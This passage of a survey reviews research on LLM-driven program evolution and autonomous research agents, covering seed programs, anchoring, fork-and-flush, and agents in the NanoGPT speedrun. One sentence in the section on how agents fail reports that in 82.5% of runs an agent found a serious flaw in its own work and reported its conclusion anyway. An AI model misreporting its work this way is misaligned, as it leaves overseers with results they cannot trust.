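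The expert rule scored 0.613 on these cases before any search. Neither unseeded method reached that score on average, and only searches that started from the expert rule or the champion exceeded it. The champion came from an earlier search, so the result in its row took more than 64 proposals.

The most surprising seed is the crude rule, which scored about −0.02 on the fresh cases, far below evolution from scratch, yet raised the average result by 0.2 when added. The loop takes parents only from the four best programs, so the crude rule could influence a run only if it ranked in the top four of the first 17. It must have helped because most of the model's own first attempts were even worse. If a stronger model wrote better first attempts, the same seed might never appear in a prompt.

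On the fresh cases, the expert rule initially scored 0.629 higher than the crude rule. After 64 proposals, the gap had shrunk to 0.148, which gives a retained seed gap of 0.24. Scores were still rising when the budget ran out, so a longer search might have reduced the gap further.

Stronger seeds also made the result more predictable. The standard deviation across runs was 0.219 for the crude rule, 0.045 for the expert rule and 0.007 for the champion. This is partly because the loop can always fall back on its seed. The search also barely improved the champion, so chance had little effect on its results.

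### Two implementations of the same algorithm

*RLDISCOVER* provides the largest set of matched comparisons. It evolved SAC, a method for training agents through rewards, on nine simulated movement tasks. For each task, one search started from the researchers' own SAC code and another from a public implementation, with the same network size and hyperparameters. Each search was limited to 240 candidate programs. It tested most of them in short training runs and trained only the finalists in full, three times each.

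The table shows average rewards, with the retained seed gap, R, calculated from the unrounded figures:

| Task | Own code, seed to final | Public code, seed to final | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 680 to 971 | 968 to 973 | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 to 9,054 | 11,002 to 11,065 | 0.34 |
| Cheetah, running | 302 to 647 | 713 to 856 | 0.51 |
| Walker, running | 488 to 586 | 753 to 773 | 0.70 |
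| Walker2d | 3,883 to 5,430 | 4,672 to 4,690 | −0.94 |
| Ant | 3,733 to 3,786 | 4,075 to 5,189 | 4.10 |
| Hopper | 2,475 to 2,781 | 2,361 to 2,833 | −0.45 |
| Humanoid | 4,999 to 5,281 | 5,166 to 5,644 | 2.17 |
| Quadruped, walking | 932 to 940 | 925 to 941 | −0.15 |

The average difference between the two versions across the nine tasks fell from 23.4% before the search to 13.1% after it. R is most informative in the first four rows, where the seeds differed by about 30% or more. In those rows, the share of the head start that survived ranged from almost none to 70%. It was lowest for the walking task because both programs ended close to the maximum score of 1,000.

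In most of the other rows, the difference between the seeds is too small for R to mean much. For example, the two Ant seeds were 342 points apart, but the standard deviation across training runs of the same seed program was more than 500.

*RLDISCOVER* concludes that a large seed advantage lasts and a small one doesn't. This fits the seven tasks where the gap narrowed, but a small lead grew on Humanoid and Ant. A safer conclusion is that a small lead doesn't predict which search will finish ahead.

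The one large reversal, on Walker2d, appeared only after the researchers resumed the search from their own code, which raised its normalized score from 0.760 to 0.905. Before that extra search, the better seed, the public code, was still ahead at 0.782, and R was about 0.16.

On four of the nine tasks, the search that started from the researchers' own code ended with a lower score than the public code had before any search. Each search used about 87 GPU-hours for evaluation, so on those tasks someone with a limited budget would have done better to download the public code and run no search. Searching from the public code didn't add much either, since six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined standard deviation of the scores before and after.

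Evolution made some of the same changes to both seeds. SAC trains part of its network by penalizing squared errors, and most of the evolved programs replaced this with a penalty that grows more slowly for large errors. Across all 17 SAC tasks, 16 of the best programs did so. DQN used a penalty of this kind in 2015, so the language model may already have known it. Both seeds implemented the same algorithm, so these experiments can't show what would happen with seeds that implement different algorithms.

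On Ant, the search that started from the researchers' own code left three of the five editable components unchanged and gained 1.4%, compared with 27.3% for the search that started from the public code. *RLDISCOVER* attributes the small gain to insufficient search and recommends a stronger seed. But each seed had only one search, so bad luck would explain the small gain equally well.

### A gap that narrowed but didn't close

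Ma and colleagues tested two seed programs on a mathematical problem about how strongly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. Their system trains one model to improve the search loop's instructions and tools, while a second, fixed model writes the solutions. The gap between the two runs' scores narrowed from 0.013 to 0.007 over 15 rounds. The run from the weaker seed passed the other run's starting score by the third round but never caught up with that run. Ma and colleagues conclude that the final score still depends on the initial program.

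That conclusion rests on one run per seed, and the size of the original gap is uncertain. The weaker program's own reported score is 0.856, but its curve begins at 0.896, which suggests the first point already includes some search. If the stronger program's 0.909 is its score before any search, the original gap was 0.053, and R would be below 0.2 instead of the 0.54 calculated earlier from the curves.

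The researchers also started from a program that another system had already raised to 0.941, and their system raised it to 0.948. The three starting programs finished in the same order by score as they started. But other factors made a larger difference on the same problem. Two searches that used GPT-5.5 to write solutions, but inherited different search loops from smaller models, ended at 0.934 and 0.964. That gap is about four times the final gap between the two original seeds.

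### When a better seed gives a worse result

Cheng and colleagues found that the better choice of seed depended on the task. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on a problem called LLM-SQL, in which a language model processes every row of a table. The model can reuse earlier work when consecutive rows begin with the same text, so the evolved program reorders rows and columns to make this happen more often. The score depends 95% on how much text the model can reuse and 5% on the reordering program's speed.

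The search stagnated when it started from a very simple seed that never reordered columns, and it never found that different rows can use different column orders. When the researchers started from the best published algorithm instead, 100 iterations produced a program with a similar reuse rate that ran about three times as fast. The speedup came largely from replacing slow library functions and storing counts instead of recomputing them. The program kept the algorithm's central idea of grouping rows by long values that occur often.

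On a problem called Can't Be Late, starting from a stronger seed led to worse programs. The task is to finish a computing job by a deadline at the lowest cost. Cheap machines are available, but the cloud provider can withdraw them at any time, while reliable machines cost more. One seed was a simple greedy rule that uses cheap machines until the deadline is at risk. The stronger seed, a published method called Uniform Progress, tries to keep the job on a steady schedule. The search produced better programs from the greedy rule, and Cheng and colleagues say that starting from Uniform Progress restricted exploration.

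The best program evolved from the greedy start cost about 6% less than Uniform Progress. The evolved program records how long cheap machines usually remain available and sometimes waits for a better opportunity. Uniform Progress accepts every cheap machine, even one that will soon become unavailable, so it wastes time switching.

Starting from the weaker rule was still risky. Cheng and colleagues ran three different search loops on this problem, each with two language models and three runs per model. The published method, Uniform Progress, had an average cost of 101.7. One loop beat it with both models, at 99.1 and 95.7, but the other two used their whole budget and ended between 105.0 and 112.7. If those two had started from Uniform Progress, they could at least have fallen back on it.

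The researchers suggest starting with three to five different programs as a compromise. On LLM-SQL, the published algorithm scored 0.692, and when it was the seed on every island, the final score never exceeded 0.74. The researchers then gave the islands structurally different seeds, ranging from basic column reordering to rules that used statistics about each column. One island reached 0.7755, and only runs with these varied seeds passed 0.74.

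The task itself did not set the 0.74 limit, since Ma and colleagues list a score of nearly 0.80 for another system, though they treat results on this benchmark with caution. Variety may not have caused the improvement. Only one island reached the top score, so its seed may have been a better starting point, and using that seed on every island might have worked just as well. Sakarvadia and colleagues also study the choice of starting solutions in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*.

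### Recovering from a seed that contains nothing useful

How much a poor seed hurts the results also depends on the search loop. *EPOCH* (Gungordu, Tursucular and colleagues, 2026) compares a method of the same name with an earlier one called CALM. Both methods search for rules that build a travelling salesman tour by choosing the next city, and both train a small language model on the results during the search. The standard seed compares cities using several distance measures. The weak seed gives every city the same score, so it picks the next city arbitrarily.

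Each method could generate 1,000 rules. The table shows how much longer the tours from the best single rule were than those of a near-optimal solver, for maps of 50 cities:

| Method and model | Standard seed | Weak seed |
|---|---|---|
| CALM, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% ± 0.3 | 15.9% ± 2.7 |
| CALM, Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0% ± 0.2 | 16.7% ± 3.9 |
| EPOCH, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.6% ± 0.3 | 11.4% ± 1.4 |
| EPOCH, Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.8% ± 0.2 | 10.9% ± 1.5 |

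The two methods were almost equal with the standard seed, but with the weak one, CALM's excess length rose by about 60% and EPOCH's by 10 to 20%. The standard deviation between runs, given after each ± sign, grew at least fivefold for both methods. As in the network-control study, a good seed made the results both better and more predictable.

Gungordu and colleagues attribute the result to how EPOCH evaluates its rules. CALM gives each rule a single average score, whereas EPOCH records how well the rule does on each of 64 training maps. EPOCH can therefore keep and build on a rule that is mediocre overall but better than any other on a few maps.

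The methods' restart procedures may also matter. When CALM stops improving, it resets its population to the best rule so far and the original seed, so a useless seed makes up half of the new population. EPOCH also brings back the seed, but alongside several rules that did best on particular maps. A separate model, GPT-5-nano, also reviews EPOCH's attempts in every round and may supply knowledge that the weak seed lacks. Changing only the seed can't distinguish these explanations.

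The retained seed gap (R) would make most of this difference disappear. A tour that visits 50 random cities in arbitrary order is on average about 4.6 times as long as the best one, an excess of roughly 360%. If the standard seed's tours are less than twice the optimal length, CALM's R is below 0.03. By that measure, CALM recovered almost completely from the weak seed, even though its final tours had 60% more excess length.

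### How much came from the human formulation

The seed is only one of the things a person supplies. Gideoni and colleagues tested how much the rest of the set-up contributes by comparing program evolution with two much simpler methods. In the first, a language model generates many independent programs and the best is kept. In the second, the model generates a batch of programs, then sees a random selection of those that ran without errors before generating another batch. Neither method uses scores to choose which programs the model sees.

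One experiment compared independent sampling and a batch method with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program-evolution system that started from an uninformative initial program. Each method had $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the batch method did so on six. The batch method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge. The experiment included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a few of these results could change on repetition. Still, the results resemble those from architecture search, where simple random sampling did nearly as well as elaborate search methods once people had chosen a good search space.

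The seed program may matter little for these problems because the evolved programs can search for solutions themselves. To pack circles into a square, for example, a program can call a standard numerical optimizer, which adjusts the circles' positions thousands of times. The language model then only has to write a reasonable optimization program.

This approach fell far short on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size. AlphaEvolve reached 593, both simple methods reached 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often try to specify the arrangement directly and, at least in their first answers, don't extend known constructions. A published construction might therefore be a valuable seed, though AlphaEvolve's larger budget could also explain part of the difference in scores.

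The uncertainty inequality shows most clearly how much the human formulation contributed. The researchers' new formulation accounts for 0.0039 of the 0.0041 total improvement in the bound, or about 95%. This is only one problem, and the researchers chose it to test the idea, so the share could be much smaller elsewhere. On this problem, however, a better seed within the old formulation would have had to beat a limit that three different search methods had all reached.

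Gideoni and colleagues also found a case where a human baseline won because the evaluator was too noisy. The task was to design a scaffold, a program that combines several language model calls, for solving competition mathematics problems. The search methods chose scaffolds by their average score over three evaluations, and the chosen scaffolds did much worse on new problems. They all lost to a simple human design that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

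When the researchers evaluated the selected scaffolds ten times instead of three, their scores fell even on the original problems, because the searches had picked scaffolds that were lucky in the first three evaluations. *RLDISCOVER* reports the same effect. When its researchers retrained the winning programs for two other learning algorithms, seven of nine scored lower than when the search selected them.

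## Why do language models stay near the solutions they have already seen?

A language model writes a program one token at a time, basing each token on its context, which is the text the search loop supplies plus whatever the model has written so far. In program evolution, the context includes the parent program. In autoresearch, it usually includes the agent's files and its conversation so far. When the context contains a program, the model is likely to write a near-copy with a few changes. The search loop normally also supplies an instruction to improve that program, which makes a near-copy even more likely. Researchers call this anchoring, after a similar effect on people's numerical guesses.

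### Retrying with and without the failed program

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured anchoring in three small coding models on 378 short programming tasks. When a model's first program failed its tests, the model got up to eight more attempts. The retry prompts differed only in what they added to the original task:

| Added to the task | Solved, 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
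|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus a request to explain the mistake first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Showing the smallest model its failed program and the test output helps less than simply asking again. The model solves 56.6% of tasks with no retries, 68.8% with that feedback, and 74.9% when asked again without it. At no model size did the test output add a measurable benefit over a bare notice of failure.

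When the prompt included the failed program, 33 to 68% of retries were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14% when it didn't. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, since adding solutions to two other tasks made no significant difference. Asking the model to explain its mistake reduced the copying somewhat, but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as asking afresh.

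All three models copied to a similar degree, but copying did little harm to the largest. Verma argues that a better model's failed program is closer to being right, so staying near it does less damage. Results from two models in another family fit this explanation. The failed program lowered performance by 13.8 percentage points in a model that had solved 20% of the tasks at its first attempt, and by 4.5 points in one that had solved 61%. All of these models are tiny by current standards, but the trend suggests that a frontier model would lose almost nothing on tasks this easy. The harm could return on problems where its first attempts are poor.

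### When the model already has a default answer

Context can also widen a search. Vigraham (2026), in *When Context Hurts*, gave ten software design tasks to teams of five agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4. Some teams also received a document, usually from an earlier team that had worked on the same task. The same model then counted how many of the task's known design choices each team had discussed, which could bias the counts. With 20 runs per condition, some of the averages were:

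| Document added | Choices discussed, rate limiter | Average of the other nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 39% |
| Earlier team's code | 37% | 31% |
| Transcript of the earlier team's discussion | 59% | 27% |
| List of ideas the earlier team rejected | 70% | 39% |
| Unrelated technical document | 39% | 41% |

A rate limiter restricts how often users can call a service. Without a document, the teams built the standard design, a token bucket, and hardly mentioned alternatives. Every document, even the unrelated one, led them to discuss more of them. On the other tasks, where no single answer dominated, the code and transcripts narrowed the discussion.

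Vigraham calls code the strongest anchor because agents can adopt it whole, but by these averages transcripts narrowed the discussion more. The proposed rule, that context helps where a model has a default answer and hurts where it doesn't, also depends heavily on one task, the rate limiter. The correlation between how much teams explored unaided and the best effect of any document is −0.82 across all ten tasks, but only about −0.23 without the rate limiter.

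Another part of the experiment looks more like giving a search a starting solution. Teams discussed 27.5% of the known choices when asked only for a system that schedules jobs across many machines, but 10.5% when given a standard implementation and told to extend it. None of the added documents brought the figure back up. Agents seem to depart from a default more readily than from an instruction. The same change made no difference on a caching task, where the figure was 44% both times. These percentages measure only what the agents discussed, so a team with a low figure may still have produced a good design.

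### What models repeat over a long run

In one typical mutation chain run by Gurkan and colleagues, the model spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs. The chains accepted every valid change, so this repetition did not come from an evaluator rejecting everything else. Each prompt contained only the current program and the rules of the language, so the model had no record of earlier programs to avoid.

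The amount of repetition depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Across 30 chains for each prompt, asking for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 different program structures per chain, and asking for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. Repetition varied just as widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure in a chain, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 225. Each model had only one chain per prompt, so the ranking is uncertain, but heavy repetition clearly isn't a fixed property of language models. Both models tested with and without reasoning repeated themselves less with it, so results from older models may overstate the problem in current ones.

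Real searches still repeat themselves, even though they add scores and a store of good programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four program-evolution systems on mathematical and programming-contest tasks. In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code a model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew over time in 118 of the runs. A repeated line can be trivial, so the figure does not show that 30% of the ideas were old.

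The best program was usually a few edits away from the seed, with a median of six edits on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest tasks. A single edit could replace the whole program, but the most common kind only adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's overall structure or made it more efficient were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the later progress was tuning. They took 15 programs from partway through the mathematical runs and adjusted their constants by Bayesian optimization, with 24 trials each. In 13 cases the tuned program matched or beat the best score of the whole run. Ordinary tuning could therefore have achieved most of what the later rounds did, although the test did not measure how much the earlier rounds contributed.

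### The better optimizers are the more local ones

The largest comparison of models suggests that they should not make bolder changes, though the results above might suggest that they should. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 15 models through the same evolutionary search on eight tasks, which included planning routes, fitting equations and writing prompts. On each task, every model started from the same initial population and made two runs of 30 rounds, with ten proposals per round, for a total of 72,000 proposals across all models and tasks.

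Models whose proposals were more novel did not finish with better scores. The strongest optimizers made frequent small improvements, and their proposals became concentrated in a smaller and smaller region of the search space. Weaker ones kept moving between distant regions without improving the solutions they found there. Novel proposals raised the chance of a new best score only when the population of solutions was already concentrated.

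Small changes seem to help because they succeed more often. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each model's proposals were from their parent solutions and how often a proposal beat its parent. In a regression that controlled for how well each model solved the task without search, an increase of one standard deviation in distance was associated with a final score 0.33 standard deviations lower. When they added the improvement rate to the regression, the effect of distance fell almost to zero (−0.02), while the improvement rate had an effect of 0.53.

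The researchers also intervened directly by replacing some of a good refiner's proposals with those of a poor refiner that was about equally capable without search. Results worsened steadily on a route-planning task and a packing task, but less consistently on a prompt-writing task.

The finding has limits, partly because it is almost true by definition that a search does well if its proposals often beat their parents. The search also chose parents only from the top 20% of the population, which gives a promising idea with a poor first version little chance. The models were old and included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even so, the study is a strong reason not to treat locality as a fault, because a model that can't improve its current program will gain little from moving to a different one.

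Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model improved solutions from a shared starting population. A model that improves solutions well may still get stuck at a local optimum, where small changes no longer help but better solutions exist elsewhere. Showing this requires repeated runs of the same model that end at different local optima.

### Eight runs from an empty workspace

In the eight autoresearch runs by Cai and colleagues that ended between 68.3 and 100.0, each agent began with an empty workspace and no human seed, so its starting point was whatever it wrote first.

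Different final scores could mean only that some runs were slower. To check, Cai and colleagues placed up to 51 submissions from each run on their map of programs' ideas. The language model behind the map judged plain descriptions of each program's method instead of the code, because shared formatting and leftover code alone tend to make programs from the same run look alike.

Later submissions mostly stayed in the same region of the map as earlier ones, even though the search loop regularly summarized the agent's chat history. The researchers call these regions "idea basins", meaning clusters of similar programs rather than basins in the hill-climbing sense. The map predicted 85% of the judgments held back for testing, compared with 56% for a rule based only on which run each program came from. A different mapping method reached 83%. However, one model wrote all the descriptions and made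 all the judgments, so any blind spot it has would affect both maps.

On some tasks, a run's score was related to the region it was in. On one programming-contest problem, where scores ranged from 7.8 to 59.8, the two best runs were in the same region and all the others were in another. On a job-scheduling task, however, the regions overlapped and runs moved freely between them.

How much results vary between runs probably depends on how hard the task is for the model. Cai and colleagues tested this with three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on logic puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables. Results varied little when the puzzle was trivial or far too hard, and most when the model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver. Better models should therefore give more consistent results on today's tasks, but their results may vary just as much on harder ones.

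### Clearing the history and choosing among branches

Cai and colleagues' remedy, fork-and-flush, keeps an agent's files but clears its chat history and tries several continuations:

1. Four agents start from empty workspaces, each with about 6% of the budget. The one with the best score continues alone.
2. After a third of the budget, the search loop copies that agent's files into four new workspaces. Four agents continue from the copies with no chat history, again with about 6% of the budget each.
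3. The best of the four continues alone, and the search loop branches once more after two-thirds of the budget.

The researchers compared this with a single long run and with the best of four independent runs that each had a quarter of the budget. Budgets ranged from about $60 to $1,000 per run. The agents used GPT-5.6 Terra on eleven tasks and GPT-5.5 on two, so this evidence comes from much stronger models than Verma's. Mean scores on five of the 13 tasks, each on its own scale, were:

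| Task | Single run | Best of four | Fork-and-flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes into a rectangle | 88.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| Contest problem with scores from 7.8 to 59.8 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 57.5 |
| Ordering 1,000 elements at the lowest cost | 24.6 | 26.2 | 49.5 |
| Locating a source of groundwater pollution | 64.6 | 76.5 | 85.9 |
| Recovering secret keys from weakened encryption | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |

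Fork-and-flush had the highest mean on every task except encryption, where a single uninterrupted run did best. With scores on each task rescaled to a 0–1 range, fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the best of four and 0.47 for a single run.

Branching and clearing the history each improved results. On the eleven tasks that were cheaper to run, the average score was 0.45 for a single run, 0.55 with clearing alone, 0.57 with branching alone, and 0.71 with both. Clearing alone was unreliable. It scored below an ordinary single run on five of the eleven tasks, but on one contest problem it reached 160.8, compared with 129.7 for the full method. An agent that loses its history may abandon a bad idea or a good one, and branching lets the search loop keep whichever continuation scores best.

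In one run on the shape-packing task, a branch moved far from the earlier solutions. Its first submission after a fork moved 43 times the typical distance between consecutive submissions, whereas no single run moved more than 4.4 times that distance after the first quarter of the budget. The branch finished at 93.9, while the median single run reached 84.6. All four branches from the fork had no chat history, but the other three moved no further than that typical distance, apparently because the inherited code was enough to keep them in place.

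Telling agents to choose a different approach didn't measurably help either. In each later round, two of the four branches were told to do this even if the score fell at first. Those branches won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Training as a second starting point

An agent that starts in an empty workspace still uses what its model learned in training. The rate-limiter teams immediately chose a token bucket, although nobody had shown them one.

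In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tried to measure how far a loop gets beyond what its model can already produce. The system makes an agent follow the scientific method by stating a hypothesis, predicting the score, writing and testing the code, and explaining any difference between the predicted and actual scores. The task was to write an algorithm that finds the short DNA patterns where proteins bind. Smith ran ten versions of the loop, most with some part of the procedure removed, ten times each for 15 rounds, and compared them with independent single attempts by the same model, GLM-4.7.

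| Method | Mean best score after 15 attempts, tuning benchmark | Best program on separate genomic data |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 0.846 | 0.876 |
| Loop with the full scientific procedure | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Loop with a minimal prompt | 0.890 | 0.874 |

Seven of the ten loops did not beat independent attempts that used a prompt without the scientific procedure. The full procedure did worse than independent attempts and used more than seven times as many tokens. The minimal prompt contained only the problem, the scoring interface, the baseline and the last attempt. This prompt clearly won on the tuning benchmark, but on genomic data its best program was no better than the best independent attempt. Part of the gain on the benchmark was overfitting. In another version of the loop, one run's score on the genomic data fell from 0.844 to 0.699 while its benchmark score kept rising.

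Smith concludes that "no process reliably exceeded what its prior contained". The prior is what the model could already produce from training. One evolved program did reach 0.882 on the genomic data, but repeat runs of the same set-up didn't match it.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. In practice, "what its prior contained" means the best of about 200 independent attempts. A model could in principle write any program in one attempt, however improbable, so the limit depends on how many attempts the experimenter makes. All the versions also shared one baseline algorithm, which makes it hard to separate the influence of training from that of an ordinary seed. The evidence comes from one model, on a problem with three decades of published methods to learn from. The experiment does show that a loop should have to beat the same number of independent attempts before anyone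 credits its improvements to reasoning about earlier results.

A model's tendencies can also limit which explanations an agent considers. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight pairings of a model and a search loop on 100 research tasks based on published papers. A judging agent sorted the failures in the 800 runs into 45 types. In one type, frame-lock, the agent settles on a narrow set of hypotheses while planning.

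Fei and colleagues count frame-lock together with shallow literature searches and a lack of scepticism, so their figures show only that it occurred in at most about a quarter of the runs. Getting stuck on local improvements, stopping too early and clinging to a failed approach together account for about 3% of all recorded failures. Far more often, in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and reported its conclusion anyway.

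Frame-lock may be more common than these counts indicate, because an agent that never thinks of a second hypothesis leaves nothing in its logs for a judge to compare with the first. For the same reason, Fei and colleagues argue that a search loop can't detect this failure from outside, and that the remedy has to come from better models.

They attribute the failures to an underlying weakness in the models because the same failures appeared in all eight pairings of model and search loop. But six of the pairings used the same search loop, and no model ran in more than one loop, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the loop. The search loop seems to matter as well, since Fork-and-flush got better results from the same models with the same tools and budget.

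## Do AI research agents mostly tune the baseline they are given?

An AI research agent can improve a baseline by tuning its hyperparameters, adding a published method, or inventing a new one. In experiments from 2026, agents usually put more effort into tuning than into anything else. But many of their largest gains came from published methods, and almost none came from a method that the researchers considered new. Studies reach different conclusions about whether agents mostly tune, partly because some count the agents' attempts while others identify which changes raised the score.

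### One file and five minutes

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released the original autoresearch program in March 2026. It repeats five steps.

1. The agent reads a single file of code that trains a small language model, along with the results of earlier experiments.
2. It edits the file. It may change the network, the optimizer, the hyperparameters or the training loop, but not the code that prepares the data and measures the result.
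3. The file runs for exactly five minutes on one GPU.
4. The evaluator measures how many bits the trained model needs per byte of unseen text. Lower is better.
5. The loop keeps the edit if the score improved, and otherwise restores the previous version.

The loop hill-climbs from a starting solution that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. Its five-minute training limit favours changes that improve results at once. It would discard a larger network that does better after an hour of training but worse after five minutes, or a new optimizer that does worse only because its learning rate is still wrong.

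In one run of about 700 experiments on a small model, Karpathy's agent kept about 20 changes. Together they also cut the time needed to train a larger model by 11%. By Karpathy's account, the agent added a missing scaling factor to the attention calculation and regularization to some parameters that had none. It also widened an attention window and found better values for AdamW's settings, the weight-decay schedule and the initial weights. Most of these changes corrected or retuned something the script already contained. The scaling factor is a partial exception, because a search over the existing settings couldn't have added it.

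In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary tuning could do as well on the same task. They extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's script, including the network's depth, the batch size and several learning rates, and gave them to standard optimizers. The optimizers included TPE (a form of Bayesian optimization) and CMA-ES (an evolutionary method that learns which settings to change together). Every method started from Karpathy's values and made three 24-hour runs.

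| Method | What it could change | Mean best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's script, unchanged | – | 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5 27B | Whole file | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole file | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES, with Opus 4.6 making 30% of the proposals | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

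The agent with Opus 4.6 could rewrite the whole file, while TPE could change only the 14 settings, but their scores differed by just 0.0002, much less than the variation between runs. On this task, being able to change the network and the optimizer gave the agent no measurable advantage over tuning. This doesn't prove that the agent's edits were just tuning, since different changes can lead to the same score.

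The agent that could change only the 14 settings stayed closest to its seed. Its consecutive proposals were on average 0.06 apart, compared with 0.41 for TPE, with each setting's range rescaled from 0 to 1. It achieved about 4% of TPE's improvement. Both started from the same values, so the seed alone can't explain the difference. The agent used a fairly small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and Ferreira and colleagues did not test a frontier model under the same restriction.

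### Agents in a public speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as efficiently as possible. Contestants publish their code, and each record usually builds on the previous one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recommends using such contests to compare agents' contributions with human progress over time.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce improvements that contestants had already made. In May 2026, the company Intology published *NanoGPT-Bench*, which measures how much of the human progress agents can achieve themselves. Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered 9.3% of that progress and spent most of their computation on hyperparameter tuning. Claude Code and autoresearch reasoned about changes to the algorithm more often than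 Codex did, but rarely implemented them.

The company Prime Intellect ran a larger experiment the same month, on a version of the contest that fixes the network and the data. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the initial weights and related settings, and they try to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, over two weeks. Their best results were:

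| Session | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| First search | 3,205 steps (3,296 before the agents exchanged notes) | 3,100 steps |
| Search limited to new ideas | No improvement | No improvement |
| Continuation with notes from both earlier sessions | 3,037 steps | 3,040 steps |
| Continuation after people had reached 2,990 steps | 2,950 steps | 2,930 steps |

Claude Code's result improved by 110 steps between the last two sessions. Copying the human record would have provided 50 of them, which leaves 60 steps, or 2%, as the agent's own lead. That lead still depended on human ideas, and one important component was Contra-Muon, a variant of the Muon optimizer that a contestant had published. Claude Code found it only because a restart led it to check the contest's latest submissions. About 20 of the 60 steps came from removing harmful components, which the agents rarely tried on their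 own.

The agents did more than tune, since they also replaced parts of the optimizer with different methods. But when every idea had to pass a check for novelty, neither agent could improve the baseline. Bad ideas may not be the only reason, because Prime Intellect's researchers saw agents test a new optimizer without first readjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, and then abandon it. A new method is usually compared with a baseline that is already well tuned, so an agent that tunes the new method too little can reject it even if it is good.

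Prime Intellect later repeated the experiment with newer models and no internet access. According to Plushcap's summary, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 runs, each lasting several days. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, which is 81.7% of the reduction needed to match a claimed human record of 2,600.

Fable 5 did better without access to human records than the earlier agents had done with it. A stronger model apparently made up for a weaker starting point, although the rules and budgets may have differed, and Fable 5's training data may have included some of the contestants' methods. Its 81.7% isn't directly comparable with the 9.3% in *NanoGPT-Bench*, which covers different tasks, but it makes the lower figure a poor guide to what newer agents can do. The amount of progress had changed more than the kind, since Prime Intellect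 found that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

### What agents change when they may change everything

The speedrun fixes the network, which limits how far an agent can depart from its starting code. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom. Each agent received a research project's code and had four hours on one GPU to improve the project's training algorithm. The agent could change anything except the final evaluation. The researchers then ran the edited code from scratch for up to 12 hours. The ten projects included training a model to solve puzzles, making a model forget information, and removing weights from a network.

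A separate language model sorted the changes into two groups. The first group covers how a training run proceeds, such as its length, hyperparameters, or which saved version of the model to keep. The second covers the loss, the update rule, the training data and the signal the model learns from, which determine how the model learns.

Of 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 changed only how the run proceeds. The other 122 changed how the model learns, usually along with some settings. On a scale where the original code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1, these 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. A perfect result is often impossible, so the low scores are weak evidence of how close the agents came to the best achievable algorithm. The original code is a fair comparison, and 124 of the study's 290 attempts scored below it.

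Some of the successful changes were drastic. In one project, the original code trained a model to solve puzzles by trial and error, and the model solved 17% of the test puzzles. Several agents instead generated puzzles, computed the best move at each step, and trained the model to imitate those moves. Their models solved every test puzzle. Imitation learning is a standard technique, so the agents made a large change to the original code without inventing a new method.

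Even without the puzzle task, submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.182, compared with 0.128 for the others. But stronger models made such changes more often, so this gap doesn't show that changing the algorithm causes better results.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed *MLS-Bench* to exclude tuning. In each of 140 tasks, an agent had to improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as the loss or the optimizer. The researchers fixed shared settings, such as the batch size and the number of training passes, and limited model size. They gave the agent at least three published methods with code. The agent could run up to three tests before submitting.

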